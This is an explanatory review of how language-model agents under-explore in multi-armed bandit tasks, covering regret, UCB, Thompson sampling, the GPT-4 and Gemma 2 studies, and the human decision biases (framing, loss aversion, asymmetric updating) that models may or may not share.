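# Exploration failures and human-like decision biases of language-model agents in bandit and sequential tasks

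## Bandit tasks, language-model agents and the human biases in question

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among several options, called arms, whose average rewards are initially unknown. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each round the chooser picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. The chooser can therefore learn about a neglected arm only by picking it, which may waste the round. Picking an arm to learn about it is called exploration, and picking the arm that currently looks best is called exploitation. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* opens with the example of a couple choosing between a restaurant they always enjoy and a new one they know nothing about, and adds that in most such problems nobody can feasibly compute the best policy.

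A language-model agent is a language model that chooses actions based on a prompt, input text that describes the task and the history so far. In bandit tasks and other simple sequential choices, researchers have repeatedly found that these agents often stop trying alternatives too early, and that some of their mistakes resemble ones psychologists have long recorded in people. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much of it persists with a better prompt, extra software or further training.

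### One round of the task

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, used a version of the bandit task in which every reward is 1 or 0. Their main test has five arms. The best arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four do so with probability 0.4. Most runs last 100 rounds.

The basic prompt has three parts: instructions, a history and a request. The instructions describe the model as being in a room with five buttons (blue, green, red, yellow and purple), each of which pays out at a fixed but unknown rate. They also give the number of rounds and the goal, which is to earn the largest total reward. The history lists the results so far. After two rounds, it might show that the blue button paid 1 and the green button paid 0. The request is for the next button, given as a single colour name between two answer tags, with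 no explanation. A program then reads the colour, draws a random reward for that button, adds a line to the history and sends the whole prompt again. The model itself does not change between rounds, so its only information about which buttons pay best comes from the text of the history.

After two rounds, blue has given a reward on its only press, green has failed on its only press, and the agent has not tried the other three buttons. A button that gives a reward only 40% of the time could also have succeeded on its first press, so an agent that keeps pressing blue may be choosing a bad button.

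The basic prompt is one of 32 that Krishnamurthy and colleagues built from five either-or choices. The history can be raw (a list of rounds) or summarised (the number of presses and the average reward for each button). The instructions can include or omit a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation. The model can return one button or a set of probabilities over all five buttons. It can answer at once or write out its reasoning first (chain of thought). The options can be presented as buttons or as advertisements on a web page.

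### Regret, greedy choice, UCB and Thompson sampling

The usual measure of failure is regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm, summed over rounds. Write $\mu_a$ for the true average reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the highest of these averages, and $a_t$ for the arm chosen in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds the regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mathbb{E}[\mu_{a_t}]\right).$$

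In the five-button task, each wrong press loses 0.2 points. An agent that presses at random for 100 rounds loses 16 points on average, because four presses in five are wrong. An agent that settles on a wrong button after round 10 loses 18 points over the remaining 90 rounds, more than random pressing loses over all 100.

Greedy choice takes the arm with the highest average reward so far, usually after one trial of each. Suppose the best of five arms returns 0 on its single trial, which happens 40% of the time, and at least one of the other four returns 1, which happens about 87% of the time. The average of an arm that has returned 1 always stays above 0, so greedy choice never returns to the best arm. This happens in about 35% of runs, and greedy choice can also abandon the best arm later. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the greedy rule 1,000 times and found that in 48% of runs it never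 chose the best arm in the last 50 of 100 rounds. They call a run a suffix failure if the agent never chooses the best arm again after a given round. The chance of such a failure falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of warm-up samples per arm, so a longer warm-up helps less than one might hope.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to arms that it has rarely tried and picks the highest total. In the form that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, used, the score of arm $a$ is

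$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}},$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the average reward so far, $N_t(a)$ the number of pulls, and $C$ a constant that sets how much uncertainty counts. The bonus shrinks each time the arm gets a pull. It also grows, very slowly, while the arm waits, since $\log t$ keeps rising. So UCB never abandons an arm for good.

Thompson sampling explores through randomness instead. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average, draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the algorithm picks the best arm nearly every time. Unlike greedy choice, both UCB and Thompson sampling have a proven guarantee that regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, where $K$ is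 the number of arms, so the average loss per round approaches zero.

### Five arms after twenty pulls

Chen and colleagues print a prompt that summarises the history of a five-armed task after 20 pulls. Rewards can take any value, including negative ones. The table gives that history and UCB scores for two values of $C$, calculated with $t = 20$ and the natural logarithm.

| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Score at C = 0.5 | Score at C = 2 |
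|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | -0.249 | 0.616 | **3.213** |
| 1 | 2 | 0.281 | 0.893 | 2.729 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.790 | 1.117 | 2.098 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.279 | 0.779 | 2.278 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.015 | **1.342** | 2.323 |

At $C = 0.5$, UCB picks the last arm, as greedy choice does. At $C = 2$, it picks the first arm, which has the worst average in the table. UCB switches directly from the last arm to the first at a $C$ of about 1.17.

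Neither pick is a serious mistake. If rewards vary around each arm's true average with a standard deviation of 1, as in the environment that Chen and colleagues mainly analyse, a single reward of -0.249 is weak evidence about arm 0. Arm 4's lead over arm 2, after seven pulls each, is less than half the standard error of the difference. Under Thompson sampling with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each true average, the draw for arm 2 beats the draw for arm 4 about 35% of the time, and the draw for arm 0 beats the draw for arm 4 about 10% of the time.

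How much an agent should explore depends on how noisy the rewards are and, above all, on how many rounds remain. With one round left, arm 4 is the sensible pull. With 280 left, trying arm 0 risks little compared with what the agent might learn. A greedy-looking choice in a given round therefore doesn't prove that a language model is failing to explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to diagnose agents from single decisions. UCB chose the least-tried arm 46% of the time when they gave it random histories, and 9% of the time when they gave it histories it had generated itself.

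Average reward can also be misleading, at least over short runs. Chen and colleagues ran the standard algorithms on 64 bandit problems. At round 50, greedy choice and UCB (with $C = 0.5$) had earned the same average reward, 0.91 per round, but greedy choice had already permanently stopped choosing the best arm in 25% of the runs, against 3.1% for UCB. By round 300 their average rewards were still close, at 1.01 and 1.04, although greedy choice had picked the best arm in 72% of rounds and UCB in 81%. The average masks the minority of greedy runs that fail permanently because most greedy runs go well, so the better studies report suffix failures as well as regret.

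### The human biases

Psychologists distinguish directed exploration, which deliberately seeks out uncertain options, from random exploration, which varies choices by chance, as if the comparison of values were noisy. The standard way to tell them apart is the Horizon Task, a game with two slot machines. As *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* explains, each game lasts 5 or 10 rounds and the experimenter dictates the first four, so the player has either one or six free choices left. Only a player with six has a reason to explore. In some games the dictated rounds show one machine once and the other three times. If players pick the lesser-known machine more often in long games than in short ones, *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* counts the increase as directed exploration. In other games the dictated rounds show each machine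 twice, so neither is more informative, and an increase in picks of the lower-paying machine in long games counts as random exploration. UCB's exploration is directed. In language models, a setting called temperature controls randomness. At 0 the model always gives its most likely answer, and higher values add randomness. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran most of their GPT-4 tests at 0, so that any exploration had to be deliberate.

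Anchoring means staying too close to a first number, option or impression. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of numbers stop at 65 or 10 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 45% after the high number and 25% after the low one, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. *Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships* replicated the effect on four questions. For example, guesses of Gandhi's age at death averaged 71 after a low anchor and 79 after a high one. In a bandit task, the natural anchor is the first arm tried or the first reward received.

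A framing effect occurs when people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. The standard example is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which an outbreak will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain; the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. With this wording, 72% of the original participants took the certain option, according to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*. When the experimenters described the same programmes by the number who would die (400 for certain, or a one-in-three chance of no deaths), 78% took the gamble. Later samples show the same pattern, but with a weaker preference for the gamble in the second wording. Among workers on the online platform MTurk, *Online panels in social science research*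 reports 74% for the certain option in the first wording and 59% for the gamble in the second. About a quarter of those workers had met the problem before, but this made no difference to the size of the effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that the effect remains even when the descriptions are complete, unlike "200 will be saved", which does not mention the other 400.

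Loss aversion, a related idea, is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* notes that people typically turn down an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20, even though the bet is worth $5 on average. If losses count double, the bet feels like an average loss of $5 (15 minus 20), and the prize would have to reach $40 for it to break even. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* puts the usual estimate of this multiplier at around 2, but it varies with the bets people are offered. In the experiments in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, the multiplier fell below 1 when the possible losses covered a wider range than the possible gains. *Losing my loss aversion* found a similar pattern. About three-quarters of participants were loss averse when gains had the wider range,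 and most showed the reverse when losses did. A claim that a language model is "as loss averse as people" therefore needs to specify which people and which bets.

Asymmetric updating concerns learning. In the simplest model of trial and error, a person holds a value $Q$ for an option and moves it towards each new reward $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $r - Q$ is the surprise, positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Updating is asymmetric if $\alpha$ differs between the two cases. For example, if an arm pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, a learner with a rate of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones will value it at around 0.75 instead of 0.5. The learner therefore overrates an arm it keeps choosing and has less reason to try others. Palminteri and colleagues, in *Confirmation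 bias in human reinforcement learning*, found that people learned more from good surprises than bad ones about the option they had chosen. They learned more from bad surprises about the option they had passed over, so they seemed to favor evidence that they had chosen correctly.

That finding is disputed. People also tend to repeat choices out of habit, which can look like learning too little from bad outcomes. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* refitted the data of Palminteri and colleagues with a term for gradually built habit, and the asymmetry for chosen options nearly disappeared (from p = 0.03 to p = 0.88, with 20 participants). *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* reports no consensus even on the direction of the human asymmetry. This asymmetry is therefore probably the least certain of the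 human benchmarks against which researchers have measured language models.

The description-experience gap is the difference between choices made from stated odds and choices made from observed outcomes. Researchers usually study choices from experience with two buttons whose unknown payoffs people learn by pressing them, a setup that *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* calls a computerised money machine. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) summarise that people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) give an example of this underweighting in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. One button always paid 0, while the other paid 1 nine times in ten and lost 10 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1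 per press. Over 100 rounds, their human participants pressed the losing button 71% of the time. Ludvig and Spetch also found a gap when the risky option had two equally likely outcomes, so the gap does not depend on rare events alone.

Language models don't fit neatly into this last distinction. A bandit task is designed to be learned from experience, but a language model receives that experience as text. A raw history keeps the order of outcomes and any surprises, while a summarised history of counts and averages is closer to a description. A model could plausibly handle the two differently.

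### Prompt, scaffold and weights

When an agent does badly, researchers can change its prompt, its scaffold or its weights. The prompt is the wording of the task, including the story, the button labels, and any hint to explore or request to reason first. The scaffold is software around the model that handles part of the task. It might calculate each arm's average reward, work out the UCB bonuses, or overrule the model so that every arm gets tried. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. Chen and colleagues adjusted them with both supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses such as written-out UCB calculations, and reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains it on the rewards its own responses earn.

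The boundary between prompt and scaffold is blurry. A summarised history is part of the prompt, but a program outside the model computes the summary. With five buttons this arithmetic is simple, but in a task with thousands of possible situations, deciding what to count and average may be most of the problem.

### Four views and what divides them

One view is that language models do not explore unaided. It comes mainly from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who tested models released in 2023 and found only one combination of model and prompt that explored well, and it relied on a summarised history. A second view is that the models inherit human biases from the text they learn from, along with expectations attached to particular words. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) supports this view with evidence that informative labels on the arms reduce exploration, which helps when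 the labels match the rewards and does serious damage when they do not. Horowitz and Plonsky argue that the likeness to people is superficial, because average choice rates can agree while the round-by-round patterns differ. The last, an engineer's view, is that prompts and surrounding software can fix the failures, whatever caused them.

Some of these four views can be true together, since they do not all answer the same question. The pessimists about exploration and the engineers share their best evidence, the one success with a summarised history. They disagree about whether an agent that needs someone else to summarise its history has explored, and about whether anyone could produce such a summary in a harder task.

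Other disagreements are easier to test. If agents' biases come from text, new labels, a new order of options or a lucky first reward should shift their choices, and gain and loss wordings should push them in the same direction as people. If agents resemble people only superficially, they should behave differently from people right after a surprise. Reasoning before each choice might keep agents from ending exploration too early, or it might just make their errors more human. Fine-tuning lowers regret, but Chen and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from better exploitation, not better exploration. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a handful of arms and at most a few hundred rounds, and much of it comes from models that have since been replaced, so it is unclear which of the failures also occur in longer tasks and newer models.

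## The view that language models do not explore unaided

This view holds that ordinary training, mostly on text, does not produce exploration as a by-product, although it does produce the ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. An "unaided" model has had no extra training in exploring and gets no outside help in processing its history. The network design itself does not prevent exploration. Krishnamurthy and colleagues recount that several teams trained transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on records of other agents' play, and those transformers then explored in new tasks.

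### Scoring GPT-4 on five buttons

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a compressed copy of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. They ran GPT-3.5 20 times on each prompt design, which took about 200,000 calls to the model. GPT-4 cost roughly ten times as much, so they ran it ten times on each of ten representative designs.

Total reward is a poor measure with so few runs. Over 100 rounds, the median UCB run earned about 3 points more than the median greedy run, but luck gives a single run's total a standard deviation of about 5 points. An average over ten runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so comparing two such averages could easily miss the difference between an algorithm that works and one that often fails.

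Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, which lead to low reward in the long run. For $N$ runs of $T$ rounds, their frequency at round $t$ is

$$\text{SuffFailFreq}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{run } R \text{ never picks the best arm in rounds } t,\dots,T\right].$$

They mostly report it at the halfway point. Ten runs are enough to show the gap between greedy choice and the two better algorithms on this measure.

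An agent could avoid suffix failures trivially, by pressing all the buttons about equally often for ever and never using what it has learned. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a uniform-like failure. To detect it, they take the share of rounds that went to the least-pressed arm, average it over runs and multiply by the number of arms $K$:

$$K \cdot \text{MinFrac}(T) = \frac{K}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N} \min_a \frac{n_a(R)}{T},$$

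where $n_a(R)$ is the number of times that run $R$ picked arm $a$. A score of 1 means perfectly even pressing. In a good algorithm the score falls over time as the bad arms drop out. UCB ends at 0.18 after 100 rounds, or between three and four presses for its least-pressed button.

The table gives the main results at 100 rounds. Each of the three algorithms had 1,000 runs, and each GPT-4 design had ten. "Greedy rounds" are those in which the agent picked the button with the best average so far. Median reward is on a scale from 0 (the average reward of a bad button) to 1 (the average reward of the best button).

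| Chooser | Suffix failures | Evenness | Greedy rounds | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy choice | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| Basic prompt, answer as probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 0.33 |
| Basic prompt plus chain of thought | 50% | 0.09 | 78% | 0.35 |
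| Basic prompt plus summarised history | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.60 |
| Basic prompt plus hint | 70% | 0.05 | 59% | 0.45 |
| Hint, summary and chain of thought | 30% | 0.09 | 93% | 0.68 |
| Hint, summary and reinforced chain of thought | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in half of its runs, but its median reward was higher than UCB's. In some runs the agent found the best button almost at once and stayed there, while in others it hardly ever pressed it. At 100 rounds, the lucky runs kept the median reward high despite the unlucky ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran the basic prompt 20 times for 500 rounds each. Suffix failures rose to over 60% of runs, and rewards fell well below those of UCB and Thompson sampling.

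The evenness score of 0.03 means that the least-pressed button averaged about 0.6 presses per run, so in at least three of the ten runs GPT-4 did not even try all five buttons.

None of the single additions in the table fixed this. Asking the model for a probability for each button instead of a single choice replaced the suffix failures with uniform-like ones. In a longer test of 200 rounds and 20 runs, these agents' evenness score did not fall over time, and they earned clearly less than the standard algorithms.

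### The one design that worked

The successful design combined a hint, a summarised history and a reinforced chain of thought. "Reinforced" means that the request to reason step by step appears twice, once in the instructions and again at the end of each round's message, because GPT-4 did not reliably write out its reasoning with only the first request. Without the repetition, three runs in ten ended in suffix failure. In the successful prompt printed by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the hint is only a statement that the model is "a bandit algorithm", with no advice about balancing exploration and exploitation.

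The design did not work for the other models. With the hint, the summary and a request to reason, GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 17 of 20 runs and Llama 2 in all ten. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not repeat the request for these models because they reasoned when asked once. Llama 2 failed in at least half of its runs under every design tested.

With only ten runs, five failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%, so the differences between 50%, 60% and 70% in the table mean little, as does the close match between GPT-4 and greedy choice. The difference between GPT-4 with the basic prompt and UCB is unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-4 failed as rarely as UCB does, the probability of five or more failures in ten runs would be less than one in a million.

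Zero failures in ten could still come from a true rate as high as 31%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore ran the successful design, which summarised the history, again for 200 rounds and 40 runs, alongside a version with a raw history. Suffix failures came to 3% (one run) with the summary and 12% (five runs) with the raw history. UCB's rate at that length is 2%, and five failures in 40 would be very unlikely if the raw-history design had the same rate. The evidence for a difference between the two GPT-4 designs is weaker, because a gap at least this large would arise about one time in five even if both had the same true rate. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that external summarisation matters a great deal for exploration, which may well be right, but this comparison alone is weak support for it.

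A similar result makes the conclusion more plausible. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that Park and colleagues ran the same five-armed task with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that both models succeeded when the prompt gave each past loss divided by the probability of having picked that arm. Without this reweighting, GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly across the arms and GPT-4o had suffix failures. In both studies, the models explored well only after a program had processed the history for them.

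### Too greedy or too uniform?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues say they do not know why the other designs fail. Neither excessive greed nor choosing too evenly explains the failures of all the designs. With a summarised history and no reasoning, GPT-4 was greedy, picking the button with the best record so far in 99% of rounds. With the basic prompt it did so in only 52% of rounds, less often than UCB, yet it still stopped choosing the button that was actually best in half of its runs. In individual runs it stayed on one button for long stretches. During some of them another button probably already had a better record, so staying was neither greedy nor exploratory.

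They also gave GPT-3.5 ready-made histories of 30 rounds and asked it for a single choice, 50 times per condition. With the hint alone, the model picked the best-looking arm about 20% of the time and the least-tried arm 38% to 60% of the time, which looks too uniform. With the summary alone, it picked the best-looking arm 82% to 94% of the time, which looks too greedy. With the basic prompt and with the chain-of-thought prompt, its choices fell within the range of UCB and Thompson sampling, yet it fails badly with both prompts over a full run.

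Easier tasks hide the failure to explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested four buttons, where the best paid 75% of the time and the others 25%. GPT-4 had no suffix failures in three runs of each button design, although under most designs it picked the best-looking button nearly every time. Greedy choice also earns high rewards on this version, but still loses the best button in 19% of runs. This would explain why Wu and colleagues, whose two-armed task had a gap of 0.6 between the arms, saw GPT-4 settle on the better arm very quickly. With a smaller gap, even two arms can be difficult. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 struggled when the success rates of two arms differed by 0.2.

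### What Gemma 2 leaves untried

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, took the diagnosis further with Gemma 2, a family of openly available Google models from 2024 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights (2B, 9B and 27B). Their main task has 10 or 20 coloured buttons and lasts 50 rounds. Each button's true average reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each reward adds noise with standard deviation 1. The model sees the raw history rather than a summary. The prompt also tells the model that it is a bandit algorithm, the same hint used in GPT-4's successful prompt.

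Their first measure is action coverage, the share of available arms that the agent has tried at least once:

$$C_t = \frac{\left|\{a : N_t(a) > 0\}\right|}{K},$$

where $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has picked arm $a$ by round $t$. With ten buttons and a chain of thought, the 2B model covered 40% of them on average over 64 tasks, and the 9B and 27B models 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three covered about 25%. Pressing at random would reach 65% coverage in ten presses. Coverage in fact stopped growing after about ten rounds, and when Schmied and colleagues doubled the length to 100 rounds for the 2B and 27B models, it stayed flat.

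Like Gemma, Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion stopped trying new buttons early. With 20 buttons, the best Llama model reached 65% coverage and the best Qwen model 35%. Reordering the instructions and the history in the prompt changed coverage somewhat, but it still leveled off after a handful of rounds.

When Schmied and colleagues labelled the arms with numbers instead of colours but kept the task otherwise the same, the 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90% with ten arms and to 60% with 20. This counts against the strongest form of the view, because it shows that exploration in these models is not held back by a fixed limit on how many arms they will try.

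Low coverage also reduces reward less than one might expect from the percentages. The best of ten such buttons has a true average of about 1.54. An agent that tries six or seven of them at random and settles on the best of those can expect about 1.31, a loss of 0.23 per round. If it tries only four, the loss is about 0.51. Whether further exploration is worthwhile depends on how many rounds are left. With 20 buttons and 50 rounds, the 9B and 27B models ended with lower regret than UCB, which spends its first 20 rounds pressing every button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon and accept that 50 rounds are too few for 20 buttons. Their case is stronger with ten buttons, where the models' regret remained well above UCB's.

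### Repeating the most frequent action

A model that continues text may simply continue the pattern in its input. Schmied and colleagues tested for this by taking a few rounds of random play and repeating the last action up to 100 times. They then measured how the model divided its probability over the ten possible next actions. They called an action "greedy" if it had the best reward so far, and "frequent" if it was the most common action in the history but not the greedy one. A frequent action therefore always had a lower reward than another action in the same history.

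The 2B model made the frequent choice 96% of the time and became more certain of it with repetition. The 27B model made it only 14% of the time and became less certain with repetition. Most of its choices were greedy instead. So the larger model did respond to the rewards, but it used them only to choose among actions it had already seen.

The 2025 preprint of the study concluded that frequency bias is an artefact of supervised pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. The published version describes it as a problem of smaller models that may come from pre-training or simply from a lack of ability. The sharp drop in the bias between 2B and 27B fits a lack of ability at least as well as it fits pre-training. The bias might also help explain GPT-4's long stretches on inferior buttons, but nobody has tested GPT-4 on the artificial histories.

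### Knowing the algorithm and not following it

Oddly, the 27B model tested by Schmied and colleagues could describe the right method and still did something else. They asked it to write down the UCB algorithm, compute each button's score and choose accordingly. The model could use about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per round, and they collected 50 rounds from each of 64 tasks. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button that scored highest in the model's calculation also had the highest true score, so small arithmetic errors did not matter. A choice was optimal if the button had the highest true score of all, and greedy if it had the highest only among the buttons tried so far.

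| Share of all rounds | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Reasoning wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper gives the greedy share after correct reasoning as 58% in one place and 64% in another. Both figures come from these counts. In 58.1% of all rounds, the model reasoned correctly and then chose greedily. Since it reasoned correctly in 90.3% of rounds, it chose greedily in 64% of the rounds in which its reasoning was correct, and that is the figure to use. It made the optimal choice in only 24% of them. (The text puts the share of correct reasoning at 87% and the appendix at 89%, slightly below what the cells add up to.)

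UCB gives an untried button an infinite score, so the highest score overall can differ from the highest among tried buttons only while some button remains untried. Under these definitions, every choice counted as greedy is therefore one in which the model passed over a button it had never pressed, a consequence the paper does not mention. The gap between knowing and doing looks largely like another measure of low coverage, although Schmied and colleagues describe greediness, frequency bias and this gap as independent failures.

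"Knowing" may also overstate what the model does. In the paper's example, the model has pressed only two buttons, blue four times and green seven times. It correctly gives the other buttons an infinite score and writes that it will explore them later, but then writes that green has the highest score. The error is therefore in the written reasoning, before the model presses its next button. The test measures only whether the model's numbers are right, so a model can pass it and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

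In preliminary trials, Schmied and colleagues also tried blunter instructions, telling the model to give priority to untried actions and explaining that an infinite score always beats a finite one. They report that these prompts made little difference, but give no figures. A broadly similar gap has since appeared outside bandits. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents moving around text-based grids often represented their situation more reliably than their behaviour suggested. They add that their measurements cannot by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

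### Forcing one trial of every arm

A model can do poorly because it tries too few buttons or because it tries enough of them and then misreads the record. To separate these causes, Schmied and colleagues started every run with one forced press of each button and left all later choices to the model.

Regret fell at every model size. The paper describes the models' choices after the forced presses as near-optimal, though it shows the result only in a plot, without numbers. The forced presses helped the most of the seven measures compared. The others included a summary of the history, a 10% chance of a random choice, and an extra reward in training for trying something new.

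On this view, the result shows that the model could use information adequately but failed to collect it. The forced presses added only information, so they did not improve the model's arithmetic, its memory or its ability to compare averages. If weaknesses in these had been the main problem, the model would have kept choosing badly despite the extra information, but it chose well. The 27B model's behaviour on the artificial histories supports the same conclusion, since it mostly picked the best action it could see.

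The result holds only for tasks in which one press is informative. In the task that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, greedy choice starts with the same presses and still often abandons the best button. An agent in that task has to return to buttons that gave poor rewards at first, and a forced first press does not test whether it will. Fifty rounds would also be too few to expose the weakness reliably, since greedy choice still matched UCB on average reward at that point in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. The forced trial therefore locates the fault in exploration, as the view requires, but it doesn't establish that a model would explore adequately after the first round of presses.

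Newer models still have difficulty exploring. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated gathering evidence from using it, with buttons that pay nothing and a final question about which one is biased. Every model they tested gathered evidence less well than people did, but several models that reasoned at length drew the conclusion as well as people or better. The task is only loosely comparable to a bandit, because the best strategy is to keep pressing the button most likely to be biased rather than try neglected ones. In *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), models up to GPT-5 searched for the best point on a hidden curve, in a tree or in a logic puzzle, and scored below programs of a few lines in all three. In the tree search, GPT-5 without extended reasoning reached 62% of the simple program's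 score when each had 36 queries.

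## The view that language models inherit human biases from text

People also settle early on options that once worked well for them, and language models learn from what people write. On the inheritance view, the failures of GPT-4 and Gemma 2 therefore come more from a habit learned from human text than from a missing skill.

According to this view, human text is full of people's choices and attitudes, and a model trained to predict it does better if it learns how people tend to judge and choose, including where they go wrong. An agent built on that model picks its next arm by continuing a prompt, so what the model has learned about people's choices would also shape the agent's choices.

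The last step is the weakest, because hardly any ordinary text records a long series of button presses with a payoff after each. An agent in a bandit task therefore can't just copy what people did in such tasks. It would have to carry over something more general, such as a tendency to believe good news about one's own choices.

Biases can also enter after the model has learned from text. Developers of chat models often ask human raters to compare answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict the raters' preferences, and tune the chat model to score well with it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the raters' biases become part of the reward model, and that the tuned model may reproduce or amplify them.

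Language models have shown only some of the common human biases, which is evidence against the view that they inherit human biases wholesale. Tang and Kejriwal (2024), in *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, reviewed the early experiments and counted at least thirteen human-like biases and heuristics that some model had shown and seven that models had not. In one set of classic gambles, GPT-3 showed three of the six biases tested. It also gave roughly correct answers to famous trick questions that most people get wrong, but did much worse when the experimenters changed the questions slightly. Human text includes psychology experiments and their solutions, so a model can learn the correct answers from it as well as the mistakes people make.

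Much of the early work studied framing, loss aversion and other reactions to written scenarios. Models may also inherit the expectations that people attach to particular words. In bandit tasks, the evidence mainly concerns asymmetric updating and relative value bias.

### Claude in four casinos

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, in four imaginary casinos. The model visited each casino 24 times, choosing between two slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. In one casino both machines paid 25% of the time, in another both paid 75% of the time, and in the other two one machine was better. The prompt listed all earlier payouts, and the temperature was 0. Over 50 runs, Claude's average regret fell from 9 cents on the first visit to 5 cents on the last. People in the original experiment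 improved similarly.

Schubert and colleagues then fitted the simple trial-and-error model to Claude's choices, once with a single learning rate and once with separate rates for good and bad surprises. The two-rate version fitted much better, with a rate of 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. People showed a milder form of the same imbalance.

In one variant, the prompt also reported what the unchosen machine would have paid. The imbalance reversed for that machine, with Claude learning more from the machine's failures than from its successes. Palminteri and colleagues reported the same confirmation bias in people. In a second variant, half the rounds in some games belonged to "someone else", and Claude only saw the results. A single learning rate best described its response to those rounds, while its rates for its own choices were 0.35 after wins and 0.08 after losses. A general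 tendency to notice wins more than losses would not produce this pattern, because it would also give extra weight to the other player's wins. However, the two kinds of round differed in more than wording, since the other player also tried both machines equally often.

### How good news keeps an agent on one arm

The earlier example, in which a learner with rates of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones overrates an arm that pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, can be worked out exactly. If the learner currently values the arm at $Q$, a win raises the value by $0.3(1-Q)$ and a loss lowers it by $0.1Q$. Each happens half the time, so the average change per pull is

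$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.3\,(1-Q)\;-\;\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.1\,Q \;=\; 0.15 - 0.2\,Q,$$

which is zero at $Q = 0.75$. Below 0.75 the value tends to rise, and above it the value tends to fall. Starting from 0.5, the expected value closes a fifth of the remaining distance with each pull and reaches about 0.72 after ten pulls. For an arm that pays with probability $p$, the resting point is

$$Q^{*} = \frac{p\,\alpha^{+}}{p\,\alpha^{+} + (1-p)\,\alpha^{-}},$$

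where $\alpha^{+}$ and $\alpha^{-}$ are the rates for good and bad surprises. In the five-button task that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, a bad button pays 40% of the time. This learner would come to value it at about 0.67, which is higher than the best button's true average of 0.6.

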